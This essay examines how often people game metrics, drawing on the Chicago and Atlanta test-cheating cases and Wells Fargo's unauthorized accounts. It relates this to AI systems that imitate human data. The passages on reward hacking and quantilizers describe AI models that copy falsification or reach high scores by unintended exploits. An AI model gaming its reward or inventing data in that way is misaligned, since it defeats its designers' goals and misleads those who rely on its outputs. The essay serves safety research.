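# How often people game metrics and break rules, and how much of it reaches the data that AI systems imitate

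## Why the frequency of cheating in training data matters, and how it is counted

Most AI systems in use today learn first by imitation. Developers collect text that people have written, or recordings of people doing a task, and train a program to reproduce them. Some of the people in that data falsified the figures that decided their pay, some found a way around a rule, and a great many broke rules that everyone around them was breaking too. This raises the question of how often a program that copies people will copy their cheating.

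What an AI system learns about cheating depends on which conduct somebody recorded and on the circumstances in which it appears in the data. The number of people who cheat is hard to get, and it measures something slightly different, because a practice that half a profession follows may leave almost no trace in text, while one spectacular fraud can fill thousands of pages.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

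For at least fifty years, social scientists have expected people to cheat on important numbers. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the American psychologist Campbell (1976) wrote that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more it tends to damage the work it was supposed to track. This is Campbell's law, although he thought of it as two laws, one about the number and one about the work behind it. In Chicago, for example, there were elaborate precautions around the counting of votes and hardly any around the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the votes. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs and money, while the census had until recently decided very little. He took such evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal",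 and anecdotes can show that people game a number but not how often they do it.

Goodhart's law is better known than Campbell's. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, stated it in a 1975 conference paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the law's first appearance: a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it as a means of control. Formulas linking the quantity of money to incomes and interest rates were failing in several countries, and Goodhart had noticed that the formula that failed worst was nearly always the one for the definition of money the central bank had chosen to guide its policy. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits both men with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. Campbell published later but had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974. The two laws differ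 in whether anyone has to misbehave, and cheating falls under Campbell's. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) places Campbell's law closest to the "adversarial" variety of the problem, in which people manipulate the number to serve their own goals. Other varieties don't require bad faith. For example, whoever picks the top scorers on an imperfect test picks partly for luck.

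### How a program comes to imitate people

A language model is a program that predicts text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, developers run it over an enormous body of documents and gradually adjust it to give a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. It can then write by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating. This procedure doesn't reward good conduct as such, so if passages about an inspector who is running late usually go on to describe a skipped check, the model will give a skipped check a high probability, whether or not the inspector should have skipped it.

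Demonstrations, which are recorded examples of a person doing a task, work in much the same way as text, except that the program learns to predict what the person did in a given situation. Researchers call this behavioral cloning. For example, in Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the experimenter played 901 rounds of Mountain Car, a simple game about a car stuck between two hills, by hand, and a small neural network learned from them to choose the moves. Text and demonstrations together make up a system's imitation data. The system's base distribution is the probabilities with which the resulting imitator would take each action before anyone optimizes it for anything.

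After training a system to imitate data, developers usually reward it for outputs that score well on some measure. The system may then reach a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking. This later training starts from what the system already tends to do, so a trick it tries once in twenty attempts will earn a reward early, while one it tries once in a million attempts may never come up.

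### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising a measured result without achieving what the measure is meant to track. Campbell describes an employment office that judged its staff by the number of cases they handled. The staff handled more cases by holding quick interviews that did little to help job-seekers.

Falsification is gaming a metric by entering untrue data. According to studies that Campbell cites, when the Nixon administration made a public show of cracking down on crime, police improved the figures by not recording some crimes and classifying others as less serious. Loophole use follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. A Soviet nail factory could meet a target set in tons by making only its largest nails, or a target set in number of nails by making only its smallest, and still report its output accurately.

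Anyone who counts gaming has to decide what qualifies, which is less clear than these examples suggest. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school, for fees that depended on the children's gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. In their defence, they correctly pointed out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, but most people still thought it scandalous. Campbell reports that educators were still debating, however, whether a tutor might drill pupils on similar questions from *other* tests. A survey that counts such drilling as gaming will produce a much higher rate than one that doesn't. Plenty of rule-breaking also involves no metric, such as speeding on an empty road. It reaches training data too, so a count of what machines might copy has to include it.

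### Three rates

Even with the borders settled, "how common is it?" can mean several things.

The *conduct rate* is the share of opportunities in which people game a measure or break a rule. Researchers often report the share of people, classrooms or accounts involved instead, which makes a large difference. If one clerk in five falsifies one entry in a hundred and the rest are honest, the rate is 20% counted by clerk and 0.2% counted by entry.

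The *corpus share* is the share of documents or demonstrations in a training set that contain such conduct. It does not necessarily follow the conduct rate, because people do not write about things in proportion to how often they happen. This distortion is called reporting bias. People who built systems to extract knowledge from text long assumed that text roughly reflected how often things happen, an assumption that Gordon and Van Durme questioned in 2013 in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*.

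The *conditional rate* is how often the data shows people gaming metrics or breaking rules in situations like the one the AI system faces. This rate matters most for predicting what an imitator will do. It is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide which situations are alike.

An invented example shows how much the three frequencies can differ. Suppose that restaurant kitchens in some city must record their refrigerator temperatures every four hours, and that busy cooks make up 30% of the entries at the end of the shift, choosing plausible numbers. In a training set of ten million documents, only 25 describe a cook who finds a blank row on the sheet, and most of those were written because an inspector or a lawyer later looked into the matter. The cook makes up a number in 20 of the 25, which is 80% of the documents about a blank row but only two per million of the whole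 set.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct rate, per entry | 30 invented entries in every 100 | 30% |
| Corpus share | 20 documents in 10,000,000 | 0.0002% |
| Conditional rate | 20 of the 25 documents with a blank row | 80% |

The conduct rate is 150,000 times the corpus share, and the conditional rate is 400,000 times the corpus share. A developer who searched the training set and found two offending documents per million might be wrongly reassured. A model that has to continue a story about a blank row has little to draw on except the 25 documents about one, and four in five of those end in a made-up number. (A real model would also draw on stories about other logbooks and other busy people, so the table alone wouldn't predict its behavior.) The corpus share can also overstate the effect on a model. Ten thousand articles about one banking fraud would raise the share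 considerably but might not change how a model fills in a refrigerator log.

### Exposed, hidden and accepted conduct

Much of the gap between these rates comes from the way conduct gets into a record in the first place.

*Exposed* conduct is conduct that somebody has written up as a scandal. Text greatly overrepresents it, for the same reason that it overrepresents plane crashes. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022), borrowing an example from Gordon and Van Durme, points out that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. Exposed cheating is easy to search for. It also tends to appear near disapproving words like "fraud" and "indicted", so a model trained on it gets a description of the trick and of what people thought of it in the same passage.

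*Hidden* conduct enters the record as honest success. Suppose the kitchen example also included 10,000 scanned log sheets, 6,000 of which contain at least one invented reading. The corpus share would rise three-hundredfold, to about 0.06%, but no search of the documents would reveal it, because an invented 4°C looks exactly like a measured one. Campbell saw the same difficulty with police who failed to write down citizens' complaints, because there was no independent record to check them against. To find hidden conduct, an investigator needs something from outside the record, such as a confession, an audit or a statistical pattern that honest work would be unlikely to produce. A model trained on the log sheets is affected even if nobody finds the invented readings, because it learns that a time of day is followed by a temperature, whether or not anyone has looked at a thermometer.

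*Accepted* conduct is so common that nobody remarks on it. Writers leave out what they expect their readers to know already, which is why text seldom mentions that grass is green. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that, as a result, likely events appear too rarely in the corpus and unlikely ones too often, and offers this as a reason why language models have trouble telling the two apart. A cook blogging about a terrible shift will probably mention the fire in the fryer and not the log sheet. Text is therefore a poor guide to how common accepted conduct is, and researchers have to watch people or ask them in confidence. Demonstrations recorded by a camera or a keystroke log include dull habits too, so their corpus share can come quite close to the conduct rate, unless somebody edits the recordings first.

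The same practice can move from one of these groups to another. A trade may accept it for decades, but it becomes exposed once a prosecutor takes an interest, and most of what people write about it after that condemns it.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model simply inherits the distortions in its data, and the studies here concern colors and photographs, not cheating. Earlier work had found that smaller language models exaggerated reporting bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked PaLM and GPT-3, much larger models of the time, for the typical colors of objects and found that they overcame some of it. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that people who caption images systematically leave out certain kinds of information, and that models trained on the captions do poorly at reasoning that needs it. Giving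 the captioners different instructions brought some of the missing information back. Perhaps the two findings fit together because a big enough model can learn from a rare remark, such as that bananas are yellow, but size helps less with things that hardly anyone says. If so, accepted cheating that people don't write about is less likely to reach a model trained only on text, and more likely to reach one trained on recordings.

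### Why the rate matters to a quantilizer

One proposal for safer AI bases a safety guarantee on how often people act in particular ways. A system that looks for the highest-scoring action available may choose one its designers never imagined and would have hated. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more cautious design called the quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution, which MIRI's *New paper* suggests could consist of the things a person might do, each with the probability that a person would do it. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. The hope is that the score steers the system toward good results while the human distribution keeps it away from bizarre actions, such as lowering the cancer rate by giving people some other fatal disease.

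The guarantee takes one line. If *D*(*a*) is the probability of an action in the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, then

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*.

A quantilizer takes any given action at most 1/*q* times as often as it occurs in the base distribution. This is because the quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q*, then divides the remaining probabilities by *q* so that they again add to one.

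Now suppose that some of the base actions are exploits, meaning actions that score well by gaming the measure, and that they score higher than anything honest. Take 1,000 equally likely base actions. If 5% are exploits, there are 50 of them. A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the best 100 actions, all 50 exploits are among those, and so it picks an exploit 50% of the time. If only 0.1% are exploits, there is a single one among the 100, and the quantilizer picks it 1% of the time. These are worst cases, since exploits that score less well than honest work may not make the cut. A smaller *q* means harder selection for the score, and the figures rise accordingly:

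| Exploits in the base distribution | Pure imitation (*q* = 1) | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | up to 50% | up to 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | up to 1% | up to 10% |

The design therefore protects well against schemes that almost no human would try, but rather little against cheating that is common among humans. MIRI acknowledges that a great deal depends on how one specifies the base distribution. In practice, the limit also did not strictly bind the programs that Carey trained on recorded games, including video pinball, because they learned from only a sample of human play and only approximated the ideal quantilizer.

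The percentage in the left-hand column is a conditional rate, because a quantilizer chooses among the actions that people would take in the situation at hand. With the kitchen's conditional rate of 80%, a 0.1-quantilizer could make up a temperature every time if made-up entries score best. Using the kitchen's corpus share of 0.0002% instead would lead to the wrong conclusion that it does so at most twice in 100,000 tries.

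## Teachers who changed answer sheets in Chicago and Atlanta

Changing children's answers on a multiple-choice test leaves better evidence than most kinds of gaming. The scanner processes an altered sheet like any other, but the pattern of answers stays on file, and the paper often has a smudge where the child's own answer was. In Chicago, two economists used the answer patterns to estimate how many classrooms cheated across the whole school district. Investigators in Atlanta began with the smudges and eventually obtained 82 confessions.

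### Counting cheats without catching them

Earlier evidence came mostly from asking teachers about their colleagues. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) cites a survey of two large districts in which 6% of teachers believed that people in their school often changed answers on pupils' sheets. In another survey, 35% of North Carolina teachers said they had witnessed cheating, which included giving pupils extra time. Such answers are hard to turn into a rate of cheating, because thirty teachers may be describing the same colleague.

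The Chicago Public Schools gave the economists Jacob and Levitt every answer from pupils in grades three to seven on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills between 1993 and 2000. The test had one reading section and three mathematics sections. The data covered more than 40,000 classrooms, with each classroom counted once per year. After the test, teachers or administrators legitimately "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them plenty of opportunity to cheat.

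One sign of cheating is a jump in scores that fades. Children who learn more than usual in a year keep most of it. Children whose teacher corrected their answers have learned nothing extra, and they fall back the following year unless the next teacher cheats for them too. Jacob and Levitt ranked every classroom from 0 to 1 by how much its pupils had gained this year, ranked it again by how much the same pupils gained the next year, and combined the two:

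SCORE = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A classroom in the middle both years gets 0.5. A classroom near the top one year (0.95) whose pupils are near the bottom the next year (0.10) gets about 1.7.

The other sign is in the answers. From each child's background and earlier and later scores, Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely the child was to choose A, B, C or D on each question. They then looked for four oddities in a classroom:

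- a block of identical answers to consecutive questions that would rarely occur by chance
- answers that are unusually alike across the whole test
- answers that are very alike on a few questions but not on the rest
- children who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Jacob and Levitt judged a block by multiplying probabilities. If ten children each have a 30% chance of getting each of five hard questions right, the chance that all ten get all five right is 0.3 to the 50th power, or about one in 10²⁶. This treats the children's answers as independent, which they aren't, since classmates share a teacher, but Jacob and Levitt used it only to rank classrooms against each other. They then squared each classroom's ranks on the four oddities and added the squares to get a second number, ANSWERS.

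In one classroom suspected of cheating, more than half the children gave the same nine answers in a row to difficult questions near the end of the test. The class average rose from 4.1 to 5.8, then fell to 5.5. A score of 5.8 is average for a child in the eighth month of fifth grade. In an ordinary classroom that took the same exam, the average rose from 4.2 to 5.1 to 6.0.

Some honest classrooms will look bad on both numbers by luck, and Jacob and Levitt had to subtract them. If *N* is the number of classrooms and *N*ₕᵤ the number that are high on both measures, then

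cheating classrooms = *N*ₕᵤ − *N* × *A* × *S*,

where *A* and *S* are the chances that an honest classroom has suspicious answers and a suspicious swing in scores. Nobody knows which classrooms are honest, so they took these chances from a part of the data where cheats should be scarce. Among classrooms whose answers were only slightly odder than average (between the 50th and 75th percentiles), 3.8% were in the top 5% for score swings. Among classrooms with similarly middling score swings, 2.6% were in the top 5% for odd answers. Multiplying the two gives 0.1%, so about 10 honest classrooms in 10,000 should land in the top 5% on both. Jacob and Levitt found roughly 110 more than that.

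They repeated the exercise with looser cutoffs. The rates they published imply roughly the following for a single section of the test:

| Cutoff on both measures | Honest classrooms expected, per 10,000 | Estimated cheats, per 10,000 | Cheats as a share of those above both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 256 | 210 | 45% |
| Top 10% | 53 | 180 | 77% |
| Top 5% | 10 | 110 | 92% |

With the loosest cutoff, more than half of the classrooms flagged as suspicious are innocent. The method still gives a usable estimate of how many classrooms cheated, but it can't identify for certain which ones did.

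Many classrooms that cheated on one section also cheated on others. An estimated 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms cheated on at least one of the four sections, depending on the cutoffs. Jacob and Levitt summarize this as at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms a year, or about 200.

### How far to trust the estimate

The weak point of the estimate is its assumption that honest classrooms with extremely odd answers have no more volatile scores than honest classrooms with slightly odd ones. If they do, the subtraction removes too few honest classrooms and the estimate is too high. Jacob and Levitt tested this indirectly. They found no cheating when they ran the same procedure on imaginary classrooms of randomly shuffled children. In the tenth of real classrooms with the largest reading gains, children kept 81% of their extra gain the following year if the classroom's answers looked normal, but 13%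 if the answers were among the most suspicious 1%. A classroom that appeared to cheat on all three other sections was also about 50 times as likely to appear to cheat on the fourth. It is hard to think of an innocent teaching habit that would produce all of these results.

The reasons to think the estimate is too low are stronger. It leaves out subtler help, such as extra time, and a practice that Jacob and Levitt thought quite common, in which almost every child in a class finishes with a long row of Bs, apparently because a teacher filled in the blanks. It also misses much of the cheating it is meant to catch. To measure how much, Jacob and Levitt altered answers in the data. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half the class, their strictest test flagged the classroom 54% of the time. When they spread the six corrections out, as a smarter cheater might, it flagged 34%. With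 three answers corrected for a quarter of the class, it flagged under 4%, whether the corrections were consecutive or spread out. A very good teacher can trigger a false alarm, but this happened less than 10% of the time except in cases of almost unheard-of improvement.

Cheating also rose with the stakes, as Campbell's law predicts. In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon required children in certain grades to reach a minimum score before moving up. Among classrooms whose pupils scored one standard deviation below average, each policy raised the share cheating on a given section by roughly half a percentage point. The average share was 1.1%. The policies had little effect in classrooms with high-scoring pupils, who were in no danger. Even the threat to schools was fairly mild, since the district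 could dismiss or reassign a failing school's whole staff but had never done so to an elementary school.

Opportunity also mattered. Third-grade teachers, who were allowed to give the test to their own pupils, were about 50% more likely to cheat. Teachers of mixed-grade classes, who had to handle two different tests at once, were 65% less likely to. By the strictest cutoff, the cheating rate was 2.4% for third-grade reading and 0.3% for one of the seventh-grade mathematics sections. The rate that applies to an imitator placed in a particular classroom (a conditional rate) can therefore be quite different from the district's average (a conduct rate).

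### The retest

Arne Duncan, who ran the Chicago schools, read the research and invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classrooms for a retest in spring 2002, which they describe in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the ordinary exam, specially trained staff from the district's accountability office gave 117 classrooms a different version of it and closely guarded the answer sheets. The sample included classrooms with large gains and normal answers, which presumably had good teachers, and others chosen at random. These were needed for comparison because the staff told the children that the retest didn't count, so scores might have dropped only because the children weren't trying.

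A typical child gains about 15 points a year on the scale in this table, which shows the reading results (the random group's figures combine reading and mathematics):

| Classrooms | Number chosen | Gain, 2001 to 2002 | Change on retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers, no unusual gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip to the district | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 |
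| Normal answers, large gains | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Scores in the most suspicious classrooms fell by more than a year's progress in a few weeks, while those of the good teachers' pupils did not fall. The contrast was weaker in mathematics, where the most suspicious classrooms lost 10.7 points and the good teachers' classrooms lost 3.3. The district investigated 29 classrooms where scores had fallen by more than a full grade on average.

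The best predictor of a drop in scores on the retest was getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Identical blocks of answers predicted the drop rather poorly, although they look like strong evidence of cheating.

This is strong evidence that the method can tell cheating from good teaching. It is much weaker evidence for the 4–5% estimate, because most of the retested classrooms were chosen because they looked extreme. Only 24 were chosen at random, and at that rate they would include about one cheating classroom, far too few to check the estimate.

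### Erasures in Atlanta

The Atlanta case began with newspaper reporting. In December 2008, *Surge in CRCT results raises 'big red flag'* (Perry, 2008) reported that 32 fifth-graders at a school in neighboring DeKalb County had retaken Georgia's state mathematics test over the summer and all had passed, 26 of them at the highest level. The next year, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found suspicious score changes at a dozen schools in the Atlanta district.

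Georgia had the answer sheets, which neither the newspaper nor the Chicago economists had. A scanner can detect both the faint mark left by an erased answer and the dark mark that replaced it, so software can count how many answers were changed from wrong to right. The test company, CTB McGraw-Hill, did this for every elementary and middle school in the state. It flagged any class whose count was more than three standard deviations above the state average for the same grade and subject. A standard deviation measures how widely classes ordinarily vary.

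In *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, the governor's special investigators, Wilson, Bowers and Hyde, put the odds of such a count arising by chance at one in 370. Those odds assume that erasures follow a bell curve, and even then, some honest classes will be flagged in a state with thousands of classes. The comparison between districts is more convincing. More than a fifth of classes were flagged at 52 of Atlanta's 90 schools (58%), compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools (3%) in the rest of Georgia. Some Atlanta classes had erasure counts 20 to 50 standard deviations above average.

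Then the state sent monitors to some of the schools for the 2010 test, and the erasures largely stopped. At Parks Middle School, the share of classes flagged fell from 89.5%, the highest in Georgia, to 4%. Several principals suggested that the publicity had made children afraid to erase. That might explain a small drop, but the results after one principal changed schools count against it. The flagged share fell from 41% to 5% at his old school, which now had monitors, and rose from 4% to 19% at his new school, which had none because few of its classes had been flagged the year before.

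The district looked into the erasures itself, but Governor Sonny Perdue rejected its investigation and appointed the three special investigators in August 2010. They and their staff, with agents from the state's bureau of investigation, conducted more than 2,100 interviews. In June 2011 they reported cheating on the 2009 test in 44 of the 56 schools they examined. They named 178 educators, including 38 principals, and 82 of the 178 had confessed.

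### How the staff did it, and why

Some teachers helped pupils cheat during the test. Teachers of the youngest children stressed the right answer as they read the questions aloud. Others pointed at it, or seated weak pupils where they could copy from strong ones. In many schools, staff changed wrong answers on the sheets afterwards, sometimes at weekend gatherings, and some made transparent overlays of the right answers to speed up the work. One child passed even though he had sat under his desk and refused to take the test.

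The cheating was most organized at Parks Middle School. According to a teacher who confessed, he slit the plastic around the unopened test booklets with a razor blade, photocopied them for colleagues, and melted the wrapping shut with a lighter. After the children took the test, he and a growing group of teachers changed answers for an hour or two a day. The school's testing coordinator would not have tolerated the cheating, so the principal got him out of the building, once by taking him to a retirement lunch. When the coordinator noticed that someone had disturbed his office, the teacher began photographing the room beforehand so he could put everything back.

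Almost every teacher who confessed mentioned the district's targets. The superintendent, Beverly Hall, set the percentage of pupils at each school who had to meet or exceed the state standard, and told principals that she would replace them if they missed their targets for three years. She replaced 90% of the principals during her time in office. Bonuses ranged from $50 to $2,000, but the investigators thought that money mattered much less than the fear of dismissal and humiliation. At one school, the principal made a teacher whose pupils had scored badly crawl under a table at a staff meeting.

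The targets also made the cheating grow. Each year's target was based on the previous year's results, so a school that had cheated to get a high score had to beat that score with a new group of children. An honest teacher who inherited those children faced the same target. Wilson and colleagues compared the result to a house of cards. A rate estimated from a single year in Atlanta therefore covers only one point in a process that began in 2001 or earlier.

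### The trials

In 2013, a grand jury indicted Hall and 34 other educators on charges that included racketeering, under a law that prosecutors normally use against organized crime. Hall's lawyer denied that she had known of any cheating, and she died in March 2015 without standing trial. Of the others, 21 pleaded guilty, one died, and 12 went to trial. On April 1, 2015, a jury convicted 11 of them of racketeering. Education Week (2015) reported that those convicted faced up to 20 years in prison.

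Nine of the 11 appealed. Two lost and went to prison in 2018, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*. The last five settled about ten years after the trial. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that they apologized to the children of Atlanta and gave up their appeals, and in return the judge dropped their prison sentences of one to three years. They remained on probation, and their convictions stand. By then, about 150 educators had resigned, retired or lost their fight to keep their jobs.

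### Most of the schools, few of the teachers

Shortly after the investigators reported, a former mayor of Atlanta defended the district by pointing out that 95% of its teachers and principals were not implicated. Mariano (2011), in *Ex-Mayor Franklin says small percent of educators named in APS cheating*, checked the claim for the fact-checking service PolitiFact and found the arithmetic correct but the impression misleading. The same scandal gives all of these rates:

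| Unit | Implicated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Schools that investigators examined | 44 of 56 | 79% |
| Elementary and middle schools | 44 of 70 | 63% |
| Principals of those schools | 38 of 70 | 54% |
| Teachers of grades 1–8 | 140 of 2,370 | 6% |
| All educators in the district | 178 of about 4,000 | 4.5% |

The 79% is high partly because the investigators had picked the schools for their erasures. (Mariano took the number of schools from a district list. The investigators counted 90 that gave the test, which would make the share 49%.) The rest of the gap arises mostly because a school counts if even one person there cheated, and these schools had about 34 teachers each. If 6% of teachers cheated and were spread randomly across schools, the chance that a school had none would be 0.94 to the 34th power, or 12%, so 88% of schools would have at least one. The actual figure was lower because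 the cheats were concentrated in certain schools, with 13 people named at Parks alone.

The 6% is probably too low. Bowers, one of the investigators, said a "wall of silence" had kept them from identifying everyone. In eight of the 44 schools they named only the principal, and at one of these, Capitol View Elementary, 71% of classes had been flagged. It seems unlikely that the principal made all those erasures alone. The figure for principals may be too high, since it includes people who "should have known" about the cheating, as Governor Nathan Deal's office put it in *Deal releases findings of Atlanta school probe* (2011).

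For a model trained on the answer sheets, the rate that matters is the share of sheets that somebody altered, which none of these figures measures. A few people can alter hundreds of sheets in an afternoon, so at Parks that share must have been far above the share of staff involved. In Chicago it was well below the share of classrooms with cheating, because teachers did not cheat for every student. In the classrooms that Jacob and Levitt suspected most, between 18% and 45% of the children had individually suspicious results, depending on the cutoff. Since only about 1% of classrooms were in that group for any one section of the test, roughly half a percent of sheets at most had detectable cheating.

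Chicago's 4–5% of classrooms and Atlanta's 6% of teachers also measure different things. Chicago's figure is a minimum for an ordinary big-city district over several years. Atlanta became famous because it was so unlike the rest of Georgia.

### What each record would teach an imitator

For most of a decade, people accepted Atlanta's false scores as real gains. At Parks, the share of eighth-graders who met the state standard in mathematics rose from 24% to 86% in a single year. Hall publicly praised the principal as someone who "articulates a vision and mission", and a writer profiled the school in *Beating the Odds at Atlanta's Parks Middle School*. In 2009, the national association of school administrators named Hall its superintendent of the year. A language model trained on the text of those years would learn that firm targets and a leader with a vision can transform a failing school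 in a year, but not that teachers had changed answers. It might then repeat this lesson to a superintendent who asked for advice.

Documents meant to catch cheating could also be falsified. A monitor at one elementary school wrote on the official form that he had seen teachers pointing out answers. He told the investigators that an area director gave him blank forms and had him redo his report without those notes, because the public could request to see the forms.

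A model trained on the answer sheets would learn from the altered answers, but not from any record of teachers changing them. If it learned to continue a child's string of answers, it would sometimes produce a string with easy questions wrong followed by a run of hard ones right, about as often as altered sheets occur in the data. A developer would need something like Jacob and Levitt's method to find these strings.

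The written record changed after investigators released an 800-page report in 2011 (Education Week, 2011), which was followed by years of trial coverage. The report and the coverage describe the razor blade and the lighter, and they call what the teachers did cheating.

A model trained on text about these scandals would get a badly distorted idea of how often teachers cheat. Hardly anyone writes about teachers who could change completed tests and don't, so text about teachers in that position will usually describe cheating. In Chicago, teachers cheated on any one section of the test in an estimated 1–2% of classrooms. The scandal text exaggerates the chance of punishment just as much. Jacob and Levitt's method pointed to more than 1,000 cases of classroom cheating in Chicago, and they knew of only two in which the district had disciplined anyone.

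## Unauthorized accounts at Wells Fargo

Between January 2011 and March 2016, Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees for cheating on sales. Over roughly the same years, its staff opened some 2.5 million accounts that customers may never have asked for. That is about 470 accounts for each dismissed employee, so either far more employees cheated than the bank caught or many of the accounts were genuine, and probably both are true.

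Jacob and Levitt subtracted the innocent cases to reach their figure of 4–5% of Chicago classrooms, but nobody found a way to do this for Wells Fargo. The case is well documented, however. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) draws on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents, conducted by a law firm that the bank's independent directors hired. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charged five former executives in 2020 and later published details of the bank's internal monitoring. The OCC was acting as a prosecutor, and the accused disputed many of its allegations.

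### The goals

The cheating took place in the Community Bank, the division that ran the bank's roughly 6,000 branches. Its leaders compared it to a chain of stores and judged it by the number of "products" it sold, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. According to the OCC's *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, filed in 2020, the bank wanted every customer to have at least eight products, and one of its slogans was "Eight is Great". The sales goals rose every year until 2013. Executives called the goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

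Managers tracked sales closely. A daily "Motivator" report ranked districts, and any employee could look up a scorecard showing progress against the plan. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and each branch's manager ran between them to write a sales figure on a whiteboard. Daily targets went up every January for a campaign called Jump into January.

The bonuses were modest. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 a day could earn $800. Employees whom the bank caught cheating talked about pressure from their managers and the fear of losing their jobs, and seldom mentioned the bonuses. The OCC alleged that the bank dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales performance between 2011 and September 2016, which is more than it dismissed for cheating. The directors' lawyers also heard of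 such dismissals but could not establish how many.

As in Atlanta, each year's goals started from the previous year's results, so accounts that nobody wanted pushed up the next year's goals.

### How employees met them

The simplest method was to open an account or order a card for an existing customer without asking. This was the complaint in 39% of the sales allegations that the bank's investigators logged from 2008 to early 2016. One banker said her manager had told her to get the customer's consent after opening the account. Other employees opened accounts for relatives. One branch manager's husband had 21 accounts, her teenage daughter had 24, and three other relatives had 36 between them. Opening an account without consent was falsification, but if the relatives agreed, opening theirs was only loophole use.

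Accounts like these tend to stay empty, so from about 2002 the bank tracked how many new accounts received a deposit. Some bankers responded by moving money from a customer's existing account into the new one, usually without permission, or by depositing their own money and then withdrawing it. The bank called this simulated funding. One manager who admitted doing this said a new account had to contain $100 before the banker got credit for the sale.

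The bank also surveyed its customers by phone and email. Employees entered false phone numbers or replaced customers' email addresses with their own to keep unhappy customers from answering. One branch manager falsified numbers and told her staff to do the same, and at least 192 customers' phone numbers disappeared from the bank's records.

Employees used simulated funding and false phone numbers to game the checks that the bank had added to keep sales honest. These tactics may have made up a large part of the misconduct it caught. In a 2015 email, the chief executive, John Stumpf, attributed about two-thirds of the dismissals for gaming to "gaming the monitoring of the system". The OCC lists other tactics, such as telling customers that a product came only as part of a package and holding back December's new accounts so that they would count toward January.

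### Why dismissals understate the cheating

The Community Bank had about 100,000 employees and dismissed about 1% of them a year for sales violations. When Stumpf saw that figure in 2013, he took it as good news, because it seemed to mean that 99% of employees were doing their jobs properly. The head of strategic planning found it "mind boggling" that the number was so low and suggested that bank staff might be more ethical than the general population, though he admitted he had no data. Wells Fargo's directors later pointed out that the 1% included only employees the bank had caught.

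Turnover also makes the annual figure misleading. Between 30% and 41% of the staff left in any twelve-month period from 2011 to 2015. If turnover was 35% a year and headcount was steady, about 280,000 people would have worked in the division over the five years, and the bank dismissed roughly 2% of them for cheating. The other 98% would include anyone who opened fake accounts and then left for another job.

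The 2% is therefore a low estimate of the share of employees who gamed metrics in any way. It may not be a low estimate of the share who opened fake accounts, because the bank also dismissed people for other offenses that no customer would have noticed, such as passing credit for a sale to a colleague who needed it.

### Why suspicious accounts overstate it

The best-known figures count accounts. The accounting firm PwC went through the bank's data looking for accounts whose pattern of use suggested that the customer hadn't asked for them. The bank at first reported 2.1 million. In August 2017, after PwC had refined its method and covered more years, Wells Fargo (2017) raised the total to 3.5 million. Newspapers reported this as a much bigger scandal, but the share of accounts under suspicion hardly moved:

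| Period in which the accounts opened | Accounts reviewed | Potentially unauthorized | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 to mid-2015, first estimate | 93.5 million | 2.1 million | 2.2% |
| May 2011 to mid-2015, revised | 93.5 million | 2.55 million | 2.7% |
| Added periods (2009 to April 2011, mid-2015 to September 2016) | about 71.5 million | 0.98 million | 1.4% |
| Whole period, revised | 165 million | 3.5 million | 2.1% |

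Even these shares are probably too high for the kinds of account that PwC examined. PwC could not ask millions of customers what they remembered, so it counted every account it could not rule out as unauthorized, and the bank acknowledged that some customers had probably authorized theirs. But the review did not cover debit cards, or packages that bankers sold by lying about them.

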